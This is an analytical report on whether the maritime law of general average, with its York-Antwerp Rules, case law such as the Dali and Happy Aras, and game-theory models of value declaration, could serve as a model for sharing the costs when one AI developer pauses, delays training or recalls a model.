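# Sharing the Cost of an AI Pause or Recall: Could General Average Serve as a Model?

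## The proposal and the problem it addresses

General average is a rule of maritime law. When a ship's master deliberately sacrifices part of the ship or its cargo to save the rest from danger, everyone whose property was at stake shares the loss in proportion to the value of their property. The rule might serve as a model for deciding whether other AI developers should share the cost when one developer holds back a system for everyone's safety.

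Suppose a ship worth $6 million carries one merchant's machinery, worth $3 million, and another merchant's coffee, worth $1 million. In a storm the master throws the coffee overboard, and the ship and the machinery reach port. The loss is a tenth of the $10 million at risk, so each party bears a tenth of its own stake: $600,000 for the shipowner, $300,000 for the owner of the machinery and $100,000 for the coffee merchant. *General Average*, a chapter of the textbook *Shipping Law*, explains that the owner of the sacrificed cargo bears a share like everyone else, so the coffee merchant collects $900,000 from the other two. If seawater had ruined the coffee by accident, its owner would have borne the whole loss, which lawyers call particular average. The principle of general average is at least two thousand years old, and almost every shipping contract now adopts the York-Antwerp Rules, a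 standard method for calculating the shares. In practice, the principle lets the master throw over whatever will save the ship fastest without worrying about who owns it.

AI developers have no such arrangement. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI all said that AI development needs to slow down, and *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) counted competition and the profit motive among the obstacles. The campaign group PauseAI (2024) argues that nobody can expect a company to risk its competitive advantage by halting training for long while others carry on, and therefore wants a global pause. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), takes a milder position in *We Must Pace the Frontier* but sees the same difficulty. He argues that a coordinated slowdown would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".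 Both proposals aim to protect companies' competitive positions by having everyone slow down together. General average would let one company make the sacrifice and have the others compensate that company afterwards.

### What a developer gives up

A frontier developer, a company that trains some of the most capable AI models, can hold back in several ways. A deployment pause delays or suspends the release or use of a system. A training delay postpones the training of a new model while the company's existing products stay on sale. A model recall withdraws a model, or one version of it, that people are already using.

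These steps reduce different dangers. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), the economist Li Gan models competing AI companies and distinguishes the two main dangers. "State hazard" is the monthly danger of having a model of a given capability in use, while "step hazard" arises each time a company trains a more capable model, because it cannot be sure beforehand how that model will behave. A recall or a deployment pause mainly reduces state hazard, and removes only part of it if the developer's own staff keep using the model. A training delay stops step hazard while it lasts, but the models already in use remain just as dangerous until safety research catches up.

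The costs also differ in kind. One is cash spent on wages, refunds, extra testing, security work or idle rented chips. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, recommends that a pausing company move its researchers to product work and to alignment (making models behave as intended) instead of dismissing them, so it would keep paying them while work on the next model stopped. The other costs are lost sales and technical lead lost to the nearest rival.

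Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, distinguishes revenue from commercial lead, writing that Anthropic has at various points given up revenue or large parts of its lead for the sake of its mission. The same essay announced a training delay of at least six weeks. In a passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei calls the delay "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would equal half of a three-month lead.

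| | Cash spent | Sales lost | Technical lead lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment pause | Further testing and safeguards | Income from the held model until its release | Small if research continues in private |
| Training delay | Idle or reassigned chips and staff | None at first; some later if the next model arrives late | The main cost |
| Model recall | Repairs, refunds, customer support | Customers who leave or use the product less | Usually small |

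Some of these costs would be much easier to prove than others. Invoices and payroll records show cash spending. Proving lost sales requires estimating what customers would have bought. Nobody trades months of technical lead, so their loss has no market price.

### Two firms and one pause

The incentive problem can arise with only two firms. For example, a pause might cost Firm A 4 units, while the added safety is worth 3 units to each firm.

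| | Firm A | Firm B | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody pauses | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A pauses and bears the cost alone | 3 − 4 = −1 | 3 | 2 |
| A pauses and B pays half the cost | 3 − 2 = 1 | 3 − 2 = 1 | 2 |

The pause costs 4 and is worth 3 to each firm, for a joint gain of 2. If Firm A bears the whole cost, it loses 1 while Firm B gains 3, so Firm A will not pause if it considers only its own finances. If they split the cost, Firm B pays Firm A 2 and each gains 1. The payment doesn't change the joint gain, but it gives Firm A a reason to pause. Any payment of more than 1 and less than 3 would leave both firms better off than without the pause.

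General average picks one figure out of that range by dividing the cost in proportion to what each party had at stake. When the stakes match the benefits, nobody loses as long as the total benefit exceeds the cost, however unequal the parties are. Suppose the same pause, which costs 4, were worth 1 to Firm A and 5 to Firm B. Each firm would bear two-thirds of its own benefit, so Firm A would bear 0.67 and keep 0.33, and Firm B would bear 3.33 and keep 1.67. On a sinking ship, the stakes match the benefits closely, since what an owner gains from the rescue is the value of the goods saved. It is less obvious which figure in an AI company's accounts would match its benefit from a pause.

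If both firms benefit equally, sharing the cost changes the outcome only when the pause is worth between 2 and 4 to each. If it were worth more than 4, Firm A would pause without being paid, and if it were worth less than 2, the combined benefit would not justify the cost of 4.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models when firms hold back without being paid to. Two firms each choose how fast to develop while a safety threshold rises at a fixed rate. Once the more advanced firm passes the threshold, both face a risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. In an equilibrium, neither firm gains by changing its behaviour alone. When the risk is low, the only equilibrium of the kind the paper mainly studies is for both firms to race. When it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium, and the leader stops at a chosen distance above the threshold until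 safety or the rival catches up. In between, both patterns are possible, and the outcome depends on what each firm expects of the other. A cost-sharing rule would therefore matter most for dangers that the industry as a whole would gain from avoiding but that are too small to make the leader stop without one.

Gan illustrates the size of the problem with a scenario, not a forecast. Three companies race from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that outperforms human scientists in every field. They take 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe on the way. Under a common limit on research, chosen to maximise their joint payoff, the same progress takes 69 months and the chance falls to 4.1 percent. Part of the gap arises because each company counts only its own share of the danger it adds, just as Firm A counts only 3 of the 6 in the table. Gan attributes the larger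 part, 65 percent, to the contest to arrive first, averaging over the two possible orders of removing the causes. If that is roughly right, a fund that reimbursed a pausing company's cash costs but not its lost lead would leave most of the reason to race in place.

### What the example takes for granted

Both firms in the example know that the pause is worth 3 to each of them. In practice, a successful pause leaves no accident to show that the danger was real, and Firm B saves money by denying that it was. The benefit also depends on what B does next. When one company in Gan's model adopts the slower pace alone, its rivals slow down only part of the way, and the industry gets only part of the safety that a common rule would bring. Cargo is simpler in this respect, because the machinery left on board does not get heavier after the coffee is thrown overboard. If Firm B's continued work cut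 the value of A's pause from 3 to 1.5 for each firm, the pause would cost more than it was worth, and no way of dividing the cost would make it worthwhile for both firms.

The example also relies on a binding promise. Once Firm A has paused, Firm B already has its benefit of 3, and paying 2 would leave it with 1. Without an enforceable contract, B can keep the money, and A, expecting this, does not pause. B does have a reason to sign before the pause, because it gets nothing otherwise, but that reason weakens as the number of firms grows. Suppose a Firm C also values the pause at 3. Split three ways, the cost is 1.33 each, and every firm gains 1.67. If C refuses, A and B still gain 1 each by splitting the cost between themselves, so they may well go ahead, and C keeps the full 3. Each firm would therefore like to be the one that refuses. Cargo owners at sea cannot refuse, because the law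 imposes the contribution and the shipowner can hold their cargo until they give security for payment. Firm A has no property of Firm C's to hold in this way.

Finally, none of Firm A's customers go over to Firm B. This is the least realistic assumption of all. If 2 of the 4 that A loses were sales that B picks up (diverted revenue), B would finish 5 ahead, with 2 of it owing nothing to safety. Fudenberg and Koh build this rivalry into their profit formula, in which a firm with capability *A*ᵢ facing a rival with capability *A*ⱼ earns

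exp(*αA*ᵢ − *βA*ⱼ), with *α* > *β* > 0.

A firm's own progress raises its profit at the rate *α*, and its rival's progress lowers it at the rate *β*. If two firms start level and one stops for a time *t* while the other develops at full speed, the stopped firm's profit rate ends up lower by a factor of exp(−*αt*) than if both had continued at full speed, and its rival's ends up higher by a factor of exp(*βt*). If *β* were 0.1 a month, a three-month pause would leave the rival earning about 35 percent more than it otherwise would, before counting any benefit from the lower risk. The owner of the machinery doesn't get this kind of extra profit when the coffee is thrown overboard.

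### Whether anyone has proposed it

No one appears to have published a proposal to apply general average to AI. This report therefore tests the comparison with shipping as an analogy, without a draft contract or working fund to examine.

Several existing proposals are similar, and most of them deal with accidents. A post on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) discusses making AI companies share liability for a catastrophe that one of them causes. Each would then have a financial reason to watch the others, and they might insure one another, as many of the largest American law firms do, or agree to share safety technology. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) recommends a similar mutual, a not-for-profit insurer owned by the frontier developers that would cover them against catastrophic risk. Its precedent is Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which American nuclear operators own jointly. Such a mutual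 would pay after a disaster, but a company that prevented one by holding back a model would have no claim.

*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) also proposes payments. An intermediary would arrange deals in which AI companies pool computing power and data, and would charge a fee large enough to cover the extra risk of catastrophe from the faster progress that results. The name refers to the economist Arthur Pigou's idea of charging people for the harm they impose on others. The fee would make speeding up more expensive, but would not compensate anyone for slowing down.

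Proposals for pauses ask several developers to stop work but do not divide the financial losses among them. Under *Coordinated Pausing*, a scheme from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a developer whose model fails a set of tests for dangerous capabilities halts certain work, and other developers halt related work when they hear of it. Irving defends a version that one company could start alone, resuming training if the others do not follow. That would limit Firm A's loss to the cost of a trial period, with no payment from anyone. Irving also doubts that companies would find it easier to promise to pause if others do than simply to pause, since the promise would require them to act later on ambiguous evidence about what their rivals are doing. A promise to contribute money would face a similar problem, because Firm B would have to accept, after the fact and at its own expense, that Firm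 A had been right to stop.

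## A jettison settled under the York-Antwerp Rules

Merchants shared losses in this way long before anyone sold marine insurance. The earliest statement of the rule for ships is in the Digest, the collection of Roman legal writings issued by the emperor Justinian in the sixth century, which traces it to the law of Rhodes. In the translation quoted in *The Law of General Average* (Anderlini and Teitelbaum, 2024), when a crew throws goods overboard to lighten the ship, everyone must contribute to making good the loss. The maxim contains no formula, but modern courts have interpreted it to mean that contributions are proportional to value. The Babylonian Talmud is more explicit in its rule for caravans, under which travellers who buy off a band of robbers in the wilderness each pay according to the value of the possessions they have with them.

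In the nineteenth century the leading maritime countries applied the principle in different ways, which was awkward for international trade. Conferences at York in 1864 and Antwerp in 1877 produced a common set of rules. The Comité Maritime International, an association of national maritime law associations, now maintains them, and the latest revision is the *York-Antwerp Rules 2016*. No treaty gives the Rules legal force, so they bind only parties whose contracts adopt them. Seven lettered rules, A to G, contain the principles, and 23 numbered rules cover particular situations. Where a lettered and a numbered rule conflict, the numbered rule prevails.

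### What counts as a general average act

An average adjuster, the specialist who decides which losses count and calculates what each party owes, starts with Rule A. It defines a general average act as an extraordinary sacrifice or expense made intentionally and reasonably, for the common safety, to protect the property in a common voyage from peril.

The numbered rules define a sacrifice narrowly. Engine damage counts if the crew knowingly strained the engines to free a ship that had run aground, but never if the ship was afloat, because running the engines is an ordinary part of sailing. When a crew puts out a fire, water damage to the cargo is a sacrifice, but smoke and heat damage is an accident, and the owner of the goods bears the loss. Cutting away a mast that the storm has already broken doesn't count, because the mast was already lost.

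The Rule Paramount bars any allowance for an unreasonable sacrifice or expense, and Rule E places the burden of proof on the party claiming the money. The Comité Maritime International's *CMI Guidelines Relating to General Average* (2022) suggest that there can be no absolute standard of reasonableness and that adjusters should judge each case on the facts at the time and place.

American courts use a similar test, which comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's 1839 decision in *Columbian Insurance Co. v. Ashby*. It requires that the ship and cargo face a common, imminent peril, that someone voluntarily sacrifice property to avert it, and that the sacrifice save the other property. The case concerned the brig *Hope*, which met a near-hurricane in Chesapeake Bay in 1825. After the ship had dragged its anchors for miles, the master deliberately ran it ashore. The cargo, worth $5,335, came off safely,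 but the $3,000 ship was stuck for good and its remains sold for $256.40.

The cargo's insurers argued that cargo owes nothing when the ship is lost. Justice Joseph Story disagreed because their rule would fully compensate an owner who lost part of his property for the common benefit but give nothing to one who lost all of it. He held that general average depends on the safety of the property, whether or not the voyage can continue.

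The modern Rules depart from Story's conditions in two ways. Story would have refused contribution to a master who threw goods overboard in a calm sea merely because he had overloaded the ship. Lawyers still require a real danger, but *Baltimore Bridge Collapse* (2024), an article in the maritime lawyers' newsletter Semaphore, cites an English case, *The Alpha*, for the point that the danger need not be immediate. Rule A does not mention success, but success still matters because adjusters use property values at the end of the voyage. If the ship sinks with everything aboard the day after a jettison, no property is left to contribute and the owner of the jettisoned goods collects nothing.

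The master can order the sacrifice without anyone else's agreement, and the people who have to pay can dispute the decision afterwards. The insurers in *Ashby* complained that the master had not consulted his officers, and Story replied that there is seldom time. He added that too much formality looks suspicious. The maritime jurist Targa had known only five jettisons in sixty years that followed the proper formalities, and all five had aroused suspicions of fraud because they followed them.

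Parties owe a contribution only if they were part of the same "common maritime adventure", which usually means one ship and whatever it carries. Rule B extends this to vessels under tow, provided that all are on commercial business and none is salvaging another. If the vessels are in common peril and one disconnects, the disconnection is a general average act, even if it makes only that vessel safer. Two ships sailing independently through the same storm are not in a common adventure, so neither owes the other a contribution. Competing AI companies are more like the independent ships, and would have to create a common adventure by contract.

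### Losses that stay where they fall

Rule C limits the shared loss to the direct consequences of the general average act. It excludes loss of market (income lost because goods arrive late or prices fall), demurrage (the charge for keeping a ship longer than agreed), other losses from delay and all indirect losses. Suppose cargo invoiced at $20 million arrives three weeks late, after its price has dropped by a tenth. Its owner bears the $2 million loss alone. Adjusters also calculate the owner's contribution on the full $20 million, because they normally take the value of cargo from the invoice.

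Rule XVII treats the ship similarly. The adjuster values it without regard to any charter it is committed to, so a ship on a lucrative long-term hire contributes no more than an identical ship on a poor one. Future earnings also give no one a claim.

Freight, the fee for carrying the goods, is an exception. If the shipowner would have earned it on delivery and the jettison prevents delivery, Rule XV includes the lost fee in the shared loss, minus any costs the shipowner saved by not having to earn it. The court in *Ashby* allowed lost freight too. So general average can cover lost income, at least where the loss of particular goods causes it and a contract fixes the amount. The sales an AI company loses by holding back a model look more like loss of market.

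Rule C also excludes environmental damage and the cost of escaping pollutants, so cargo owners do not share the cost of such harm to outsiders. If the effort to refloat a ship tears open a fuel tank, the clean-up is not a shared loss. Rule XI does allow the cost of some preventive measures to be shared, such as those that a port requires before it will let the ship in.

### Dividing the loss

Suppose a ship worth $60 million carries cargo A, worth $20 million, cargo B, worth $15 million, and cargo C, worth $5 million. The master jettisons cargo C in a storm, and everything else arrives undamaged.

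Rule XVI sets the allowance for C. It is the value that the cargo would have had on discharge from the ship, taken from the commercial invoice and normally including insurance and freight. Here that is $5 million. Under Rule XVII each party's contributory value, the figure on which it pays, is the net value of its property at the end of the voyage plus any allowance for property it sacrificed. C's owner has no cargo left but is due an allowance of $5 million, so C's contributory value is $5 million. The rate is

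total allowed loss ÷ total contributory value = 5 ÷ 100 = 5 percent.

| $ million | Contributory value | Share of the loss at 5% | Value left after settlement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ship | 60 | 3.00 | 57.00 |
| Cargo A | 20 | 1.00 | 19.00 |
| Cargo B | 15 | 0.75 | 14.25 |
| Cargo C | 5 | 0.25 | 4.75 |
| Total | 100 | 5.00 | 95.00 |

The other three pay C's owner $4.75 million, and C's owner bears the remaining $0.25 million, so everyone keeps 95 percent of what they had. If C were exempt, the other three would divide the $5 million over $95 million of property, at a rate of about 5.26 percent. The ship would pay $3.16 million, A $1.05 million and B $0.79 million, while C's owner would recover the full $5 million and lose nothing. A merchant would then be better off having his goods thrown overboard than having them saved.

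Events after the jettison can change the shares. Suppose seawater later ruins part of cargo B by accident, and it arrives worth $5 million instead of $15 million. The total contributory value drops to $90 million and the rate rises to 5.56 percent. The ship now pays $3.33 million, A pays $1.11 million, and B and C bear $0.28 million each. B's owner bears the accidental loss alone, but pays less towards C because the jettison saved less of B's property. The guidelines describe the aim as making property contribute according to the net benefit it received.

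If the master sacrifices part of the ship instead, the allowance is the reasonable cost of repair or replacement. For a ship more than fifteen years old, the adjuster generally deducts a third of the cost of new parts, since they replace old ones. Under Rule XIX, merchants who understate the value of their goods collect on the declared value but contribute on the real value if it is discovered.

### When the sharing stops

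General average began with goods thrown into the sea, but it also covers money spent to save the voyage. According to the guidelines, perhaps the most important step in its development was the recognition that such spending is no different in principle from sacrificing property. Spending raises a new difficulty, because the bills from an emergency can keep arriving for weeks after the danger has passed, whereas a jettison is over in minutes.

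Suppose the storm also damages the ship in the example, and the ship puts into the nearest port after the jettison. Under Rule X, the parties share the cost of entering and leaving the port. If the ship needs repairs before it can safely continue, they also share the cost of unloading, storing and reloading cargo. Rule XI adds the crew's wages and keep, fuel, and port charges for the extra time. These are called port-of-refuge expenses. The shipowner alone pays to repair the storm damage.

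Rule C excludes the costs of delay, and crew wages during a stay in port are such a cost. They can still be shared because Rule XI allows them, and numbered rules take priority over lettered ones. This is a little lopsided, since the shipowner can share the cost of paying a crew to wait but a merchant cannot share the loss if the market falls during the same wait.

If the port-of-refuge expenses come to $1 million and the values stay the same, the shared loss rises to $6 million and the rate to 6 percent. The ship's share is $3.6 million, but the shipowner has already spent $1 million on everyone's behalf, so they pay $2.6 million. A pays $1.2 million and B pays $0.9 million. C's owner bears $0.3 million and collects $4.7 million.

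The guidelines distinguish between allowances for "common safety", which cover the period when ship and cargo are in peril, and allowances for "common benefit", which cover what the ship needs to resume its voyage. Cargo interests and shipowners have argued for decades about how much the common benefit allowances should cover. The argument for limiting them is that a ship tied up in harbour is no longer in danger, and that paying its crew is an ordinary cost of delivering the cargo, which the shipowner has promised to do. Story's remark that general average protects the property and not the voyage seems to favour this view, although he was deciding a different point.

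On the other side, the cargo owners want their goods delivered, and the stay in port makes that possible. A shipowner who had to pay for the whole stay alone would also have a reason to keep sailing a damaged ship. The second argument seems stronger because it concerns whether the master makes the safe choice in the first place, but it doesn't justify sharing every cost of a long repair.

Marine insurers pay most of these bills and have pressed for a narrower rule. According to The Maritime Executive's *IUMI Welcomes Revised York-Antwerp Rules* (2016), the International Union of Marine Insurance had campaigned for more than twenty years to leave more expenses with the party that incurs them. The union estimated that general average adds 10 to 30 percent to the cost of a maritime casualty, and that collecting security and settling the accounts usually takes several years.

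The 2004 version of the Rules gave the insurers much of what they wanted. It excluded the crew's wages and keep during a stay at a port of refuge, which the 1994 version had allowed, and capped the allowance for temporary repairs. If $0.4 million of the $1 million in the example were wages, the shared loss would fall to $5.6 million. The shipowner would pay 5.6 percent of $60 million, or $3.36 million, and bear the $0.4 million of wages alone. The shipowner's total would be $3.76 million, compared with $3.6 million under the 1994 or 2016 version. Leaving aside a small correction to the ship's value, the 2004 version would shift $0.16 million from the cargo owners to the shipowner.

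Insurers had won the argument over the 2004 version at the drafting conference, but they do not write the contracts of carriage, and shipowners refused to use it. The International Chamber of Shipping, the shipowners' trade body, complained in *ICS Pushing for Balanced Update of York Antwerp Rules* that the 2004 version did not balance the parties' interests fairly, and acknowledged that most contracts still incorporated the 1994 one. BIMCO, the shipowners' association that publishes many of the industry's standard contracts, left the new version out of its forms.

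The 2016 version was a compromise. Shipowners got back the allowance for crew wages but gave up a 2 percent commission on the money they advanced, according to *York-Antwerp Rules 2016*, a summary by the law firm HFW (2016). A floating interest rate replaced the fixed 7 percent that cargo interests had considered too high. The episode shows a risk for any cost-sharing scheme that rests on contract, because the side whose consent is needed can keep using the old terms.

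### How the shipowner secures payment

When the ship reaches its destination, nobody yet knows what each party owes. The cargo owners want their goods immediately, and they have little reason to pay quickly after they receive them. In most countries the law therefore gives the shipowner a lien, the right to refuse delivery until the owner of the goods provides security. The lien covers losses that any party suffered, so in the example the shipowner holds back A and B partly for the benefit of C's owner.

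To get the goods released, the cargo owner signs a general average bond, a promise to pay whatever contribution is legally due. If the cargo is insured, the insurer normally adds a guarantee and takes over the matter. An uninsured owner has to pay a cash deposit. The adjuster estimates the deposit as a percentage of the invoice value and holds it in a separate account. The standard forms limit the signer's general average liability under either the bond or the guarantee to the contributory value of the cargo.

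The adjuster then calculates what each party owes. A party that fails to send in its figures within twelve months has to accept the adjuster's estimate, unless it shows within a further two months that the estimate is manifestly wrong. The shipowner usually appoints the adjuster, who is nevertheless supposed to act impartially. In 2016 the drafters considered putting that duty in the Rules, but according to HFW they left it to the non-binding guidelines. In most countries the adjuster's findings on the amounts payable are not binding either, although most parties accept them. A claim for contribution expires one year after the adjuster issues the final accounts or six years after the voyage ends, whichever comes first.

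The case of the container ship *Dali* shows how the procedure works. On 26 March 2024 the ship lost power while leaving Baltimore and struck the Francis Scott Key Bridge, which collapsed and killed six construction workers. Part of the bridge landed on the bow, and the owner, Grace Ocean, hired salvors to free the ship. Within three weeks the adjusters told cargo owners in a notice, Richards Hogg Lindley's *DALI* (2024), that the owner had declared general average and that no cargo would be released without a guarantee, or a bond and a deposit. In June, Semaphore reports, the adjusters set the required security at 55 percent of the cargo's value, before any court had decided who was to blame.

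The general average act was the extraordinary expense of freeing the ship and its cargo, not a jettison. The owner estimated that salvage would cost about $19.5 million and repairs to the ship about $28 million. Under the Rules, repairs to accidental damage are not a shared loss. The cost of replacing the bridge was not shared either, because the bridge was not part of the voyage.

### Fault and the New Jason clause

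Rule D separates the calculation of contributions from the question of blame. The right to contribution exists even if one party's fault caused the emergency, so a shipowner who caused an accident can still bill the cargo owners for a share of the rescue. This may seem unjust, but the other parties keep whatever legal claims and defences they have against the party at fault.

Suppose, in the example, that the shipowner's negligence put the ship in danger. C's owner did nothing wrong and can still collect from A and B, who can then try to recover their payments from the shipowner. The shipowner's claim for the $1 million spent in port is weaker, because the cargo owners can refuse to pay their $0.4 million share if they have a good defence based on fault. The shipowner would then bear the full $1 million.

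Whether they have one depends on the governing law and the contract. Under the American default rule, as Teoh (2024) explains in *The Dali & Ever Given*, a shipowner cannot collect a contribution from cargo owners if its own fault, or that of its agents, caused the event. This holds even where the Carriage of Goods by Sea Act excuses the same fault, because the Act only protects the shipowner from paying for cargo damage and does not entitle it to a contribution. The Act's protection covers damage resulting from the crew's errors in navigating or managing the ship, or from unseaworthiness if the owner had taken proper care ("due diligence").

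Shipowners avoided the default rule by contract. In *The Jason* (1912), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a clause in which cargo owners agreed to contribute despite certain kinds of fault. Most contracts with an American connection now include a version called the New Jason clause. It requires cargo owners to contribute whatever caused the accident, unless the cause was a fault for which the shipowner is liable under the law governing the carriage.

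| Cause of the emergency | American default rule | With a New Jason clause |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's fault | Cargo contributes | Cargo contributes |
| Crew's error in navigating or managing the ship | Cargo owes the shipowner nothing | Cargo contributes |
| Unseaworthy ship, owner failed to take proper care | Cargo owes the shipowner nothing | Cargo owes the shipowner nothing |

Cargo insurers for the *Dali* could resist paying if investigators found that the ship was unseaworthy when it left port, according to Vincent Foley, a maritime lawyer whose comments appear in Holland & Knight's *Dali Refloating Triggers Multiyear Insurance Claim Process for Shippers* (2024). Because of this condition, shown in the last row of the table, Teoh was too simple in concluding that the clause would oblige the cargo owners to pay even if the ship was at fault.

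In one English case, such a defence defeated the shipowner's whole claim. In March 2023 the *Happy Aras*, a small bulk carrier loaded with soya beans, ran aground on the Turkish coast. The adjusters put the total general average at about $3.14 million, and Stephenson Harwood's *Commodities in Focus Weekly* gives the cargo's share as $1,271,095.89. The cargo's insurer had signed a guarantee but refused to pay. According to the Centre for Maritime Law's *Unity Ship Group SA v Euroins Insurance JSC (The Happy Aras)* (2026), the court found in January 2026 that the master had sent the lookout below to make tea, missed a planned turn and afterwards written false entries in the ship's logs. It held that the insurer owed nothing, because the master's incompetence made the ship unseaworthy and the owner had not shown that it took proper care in appointing him. The court accepted the adjusters' calculations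 and would have awarded the full amount claimed if the shipowner had been entitled to it.

A shipowner in that position has paid to save other people's property and cannot recover their share of the cost. The defence gives owners a reason to send out sound ships with competent crews. But when the owner caused the danger, it also weakens the promise that whoever acts for the common safety will be repaid. A developer that withdrew an AI model after releasing it carelessly would face the same defence.

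The *Dali* litigation may never produce a ruling on whether the ship was seaworthy. By June 2026 the ship's owner and its manager, Synergy Marine, had settled most of the civil claims, including nearly all of those from cargo interests. *Dali Civil Trial Delayed to Consider Legal Issue After Most Claims Settle* (The Maritime Executive, 2026) reports that the settlements include one with Maryland for $2.25 billion, and that federal prosecutors had indicted Synergy and one of its superintendents. None of the civil settlements contains an admission of wrongdoing, according to *Judge Throws Out Bulk of Economic Claims Over Baltimore Bridge Tragedy* (Simpson, 2026).

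On 25 August 2026 the judge allowed four cargo damage claims to proceed but dismissed most of the remaining claims for economic loss. Longshoremen, sugar companies and publishers, among others, had sued over lost business and higher shipping costs after the collapse. Under a 1927 Supreme Court decision, they could not recover these losses because the accident had not damaged their own property. The judge applied negligence law, not general average, but the effect resembles that of Rule C because both compensate property damage much more readily than lost trade.

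## Do owners declare true values? A game-theory analysis

An average adjuster can divide a loss correctly only if the values are right, and the owners usually know those values better than anyone else. According to Anderlini and Teitelbaum, Landes and Posner argued in 1978 that general average leads the master to keep the total loss small by throwing overboard the goods worth least per pound. Landes and Posner's model assumed that everyone knew the cargo's value. In 1993 the legal scholar Richard Epstein called truthful reporting by the owners the "secret" that makes the system work, and argued informally that general average encourages it. Anderlini and Teitelbaum tested that argument with a formal model and found that it holds only for owners who plan for the worst case.

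### The declaration game

In the model, three or more cargo owners each ship one box of the same weight. Each knows what her own box is worth but not what the others' are worth. Before the voyage, each privately declares a value to the master. In an emergency, chance determines how many boxes must go, and the master throws them over in ascending order of declared value. An owner who loses her box collects its declared value, and all owners, including her, contribute in proportion to what they declared. If *t* is the true value of her box, *v* is her declaration and *P* is the fraction of the total declared value that goes overboard, she ends with

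*v* − *vP* if the master jettisons her box, or

*t* − *vP* if her box stays aboard.

An owner's declared value determines her compensation, her contribution, and how soon her box is thrown overboard. The model leaves out the ship's own value and any insurance.

For example, three owners have boxes worth 10, 20 and 30, and the first two declare their true values. The table shows what the third owner ends up with.

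| Third owner declares | One box jettisoned | Two boxes jettisoned |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | 26.12 | 7.76 |
| 21 | 25.88 | 17.65 |
| 30 (the truth) | 25.00 | 15.00 |
| 40 | 24.29 | 12.86 |

If she declares 30 and the master jettisons one box, the loss is 10 out of a declared total of 60, and she pays a sixth of 30, which is 5. If she declares 19, the total drops to 49 and she pays only 3.88. The other two owners cover the difference of 1.12. But if the master must jettison two boxes, he now jettisons hers before the second owner's. She collects 19, contributes 11.24 and ends with 7.76, instead of the 15 she would have had if she had declared 30. The group loses too, because the box left on board is worth 20 instead of 30.

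If she knew the other declarations and cared only about her average result, declaring 19 would beat declaring the true value when losing one box was more than about six and a half times as likely as losing two. Declaring 21 would be even better, because it beats the true value in both columns. But she doesn't know that the next box is worth 20, so she can't reliably do this.

### Owners who weigh the odds

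Economists usually assume that people maximise expected utility, meaning that they weight how good or bad each outcome would be by its probability. Anderlini and Teitelbaum first assume that the owners do this and that they all dislike risk, but to different degrees. The game then has no equilibrium in which every owner tells the truth, or even in which the declarations always rank the boxes correctly. The master needs only the correct ranking, so declarations of 5, 15 and 25 would guide him as well as 10, 20 and 30.

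The proof is by contradiction. If the declarations always ranked the boxes correctly, owners of equally valuable boxes would have to declare the same figure. If one owner declared 28 for a box worth 30 and another declared 25, for example, a box worth slightly more than 30 could have the lower declaration and go overboard first. But owners with different attitudes to risk will declare different figures, because they differ in how they weigh a smaller contribution against a greater chance of losing the box.

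This reasoning does not depend on the number of owners, so a larger group would not solve the problem. It also does not show whether owners will overstate or understate their values, or by how much. The published proof demonstrates the conflict using a small artificial change to one owner's preferences. It does not prove the general case, which requires more advanced mathematics.

The outcome is inefficient in the economist's sense, which means that a different outcome could make someone better off and nobody worse off. One reason is that a master with the wrong ranking throws away more value than he needs to. Another is that proportional sharing takes the same percentage from every owner, although a nervous owner might gladly pay a more relaxed one to bear more of a large loss. Even with honest declarations, the rule is efficient only if all owners have the same attitude to risk and that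 attitude depends on the percentage of wealth at stake, not on how rich the owner is.

### Owners who plan for the worst

The answer changes if each owner judges a declaration by the worst result it could lead to, which economists call maxmin behaviour. With *N* owners, the worst case for an owner, short of everything being lost, is that all the others declare the same value as she does and *N* − 1 boxes must be thrown overboard. The fraction lost is then (*N* − 1)/*N*, and a random draw decides which box stays.

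An owner who overstates her box's value fears that hers will be the one that stays, because she would pay on the inflated figure without ever collecting it. She would then end up with *t* − *v*(*N* − 1)/*N*, which falls as her declaration rises. An owner who understates fears that her box will go, leaving her with *v*/*N*, which rises with her declaration. Both fears give her a reason to declare the true value. In a group of three, the owner of the box worth 30 can count on at least 10 if she is honest, 6.33 if she declares 19, and 6 if she declares 36.

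When owners care only about the worst case, declaring true values is the only equilibrium, and the master always throws the least valuable boxes overboard. The result is also efficient, though almost by definition, because in the worst case one owner can gain only what another loses.

This result depends on excluding the case in which the whole cargo goes overboard and every owner ends with nothing, whatever she declared. An owner who really planned for the worst would start with that case, and it would give her no reason to prefer the truth to an understatement.

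Anderlini and Teitelbaum defend worst-case planning by arguing that each voyage may be too unusual for anyone to put odds on its dangers. They also suggest that the survival of general average across centuries and cultures may be evidence that owners reason this way, but this evidence seems weak because the rule could have survived for other reasons. Modern adjusters normally take cargo values from invoices, which leaves much less room for lying. The York-Antwerp Rules also penalise some lies directly. Under the text reproduced in i-law's *Rule XIX*, if a shipper wilfully misdescribes goods, no compensation is due when the master sacrifices them, but they must still contribute if they are saved. Such penalties work only when someone can find out the truth. Anderlini and Teitelbaum make this point about the rule against understated values, which they consider unworkable if only the owner knows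 what the goods are worth.

### Asking developers what a pause would cost

A close copy of this game for AI would need a coordinator to act as the master. Each developer would state in advance what a pause would cost it, the coordinator would order the one with the lowest figure to pause, and all of them would share the cost in proportion to their figures. A developer that overstated its cost would pay more whenever a rival paused, while one that understated it might have to pause for too little compensation.

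These incentives would be imperfect, but they would discourage lies in both directions. Epstein later treated this as a minimum requirement for any system in which owners value their own property. In *The Use and Limits of Self-Valuation Systems* (2014), he wrote that such systems "must bite both ways", because a penalty for undervaluing does no good if owners can overvalue without penalty. He also observed that, despite much academic interest, such a system had never been used in an active property market, even as an experiment.

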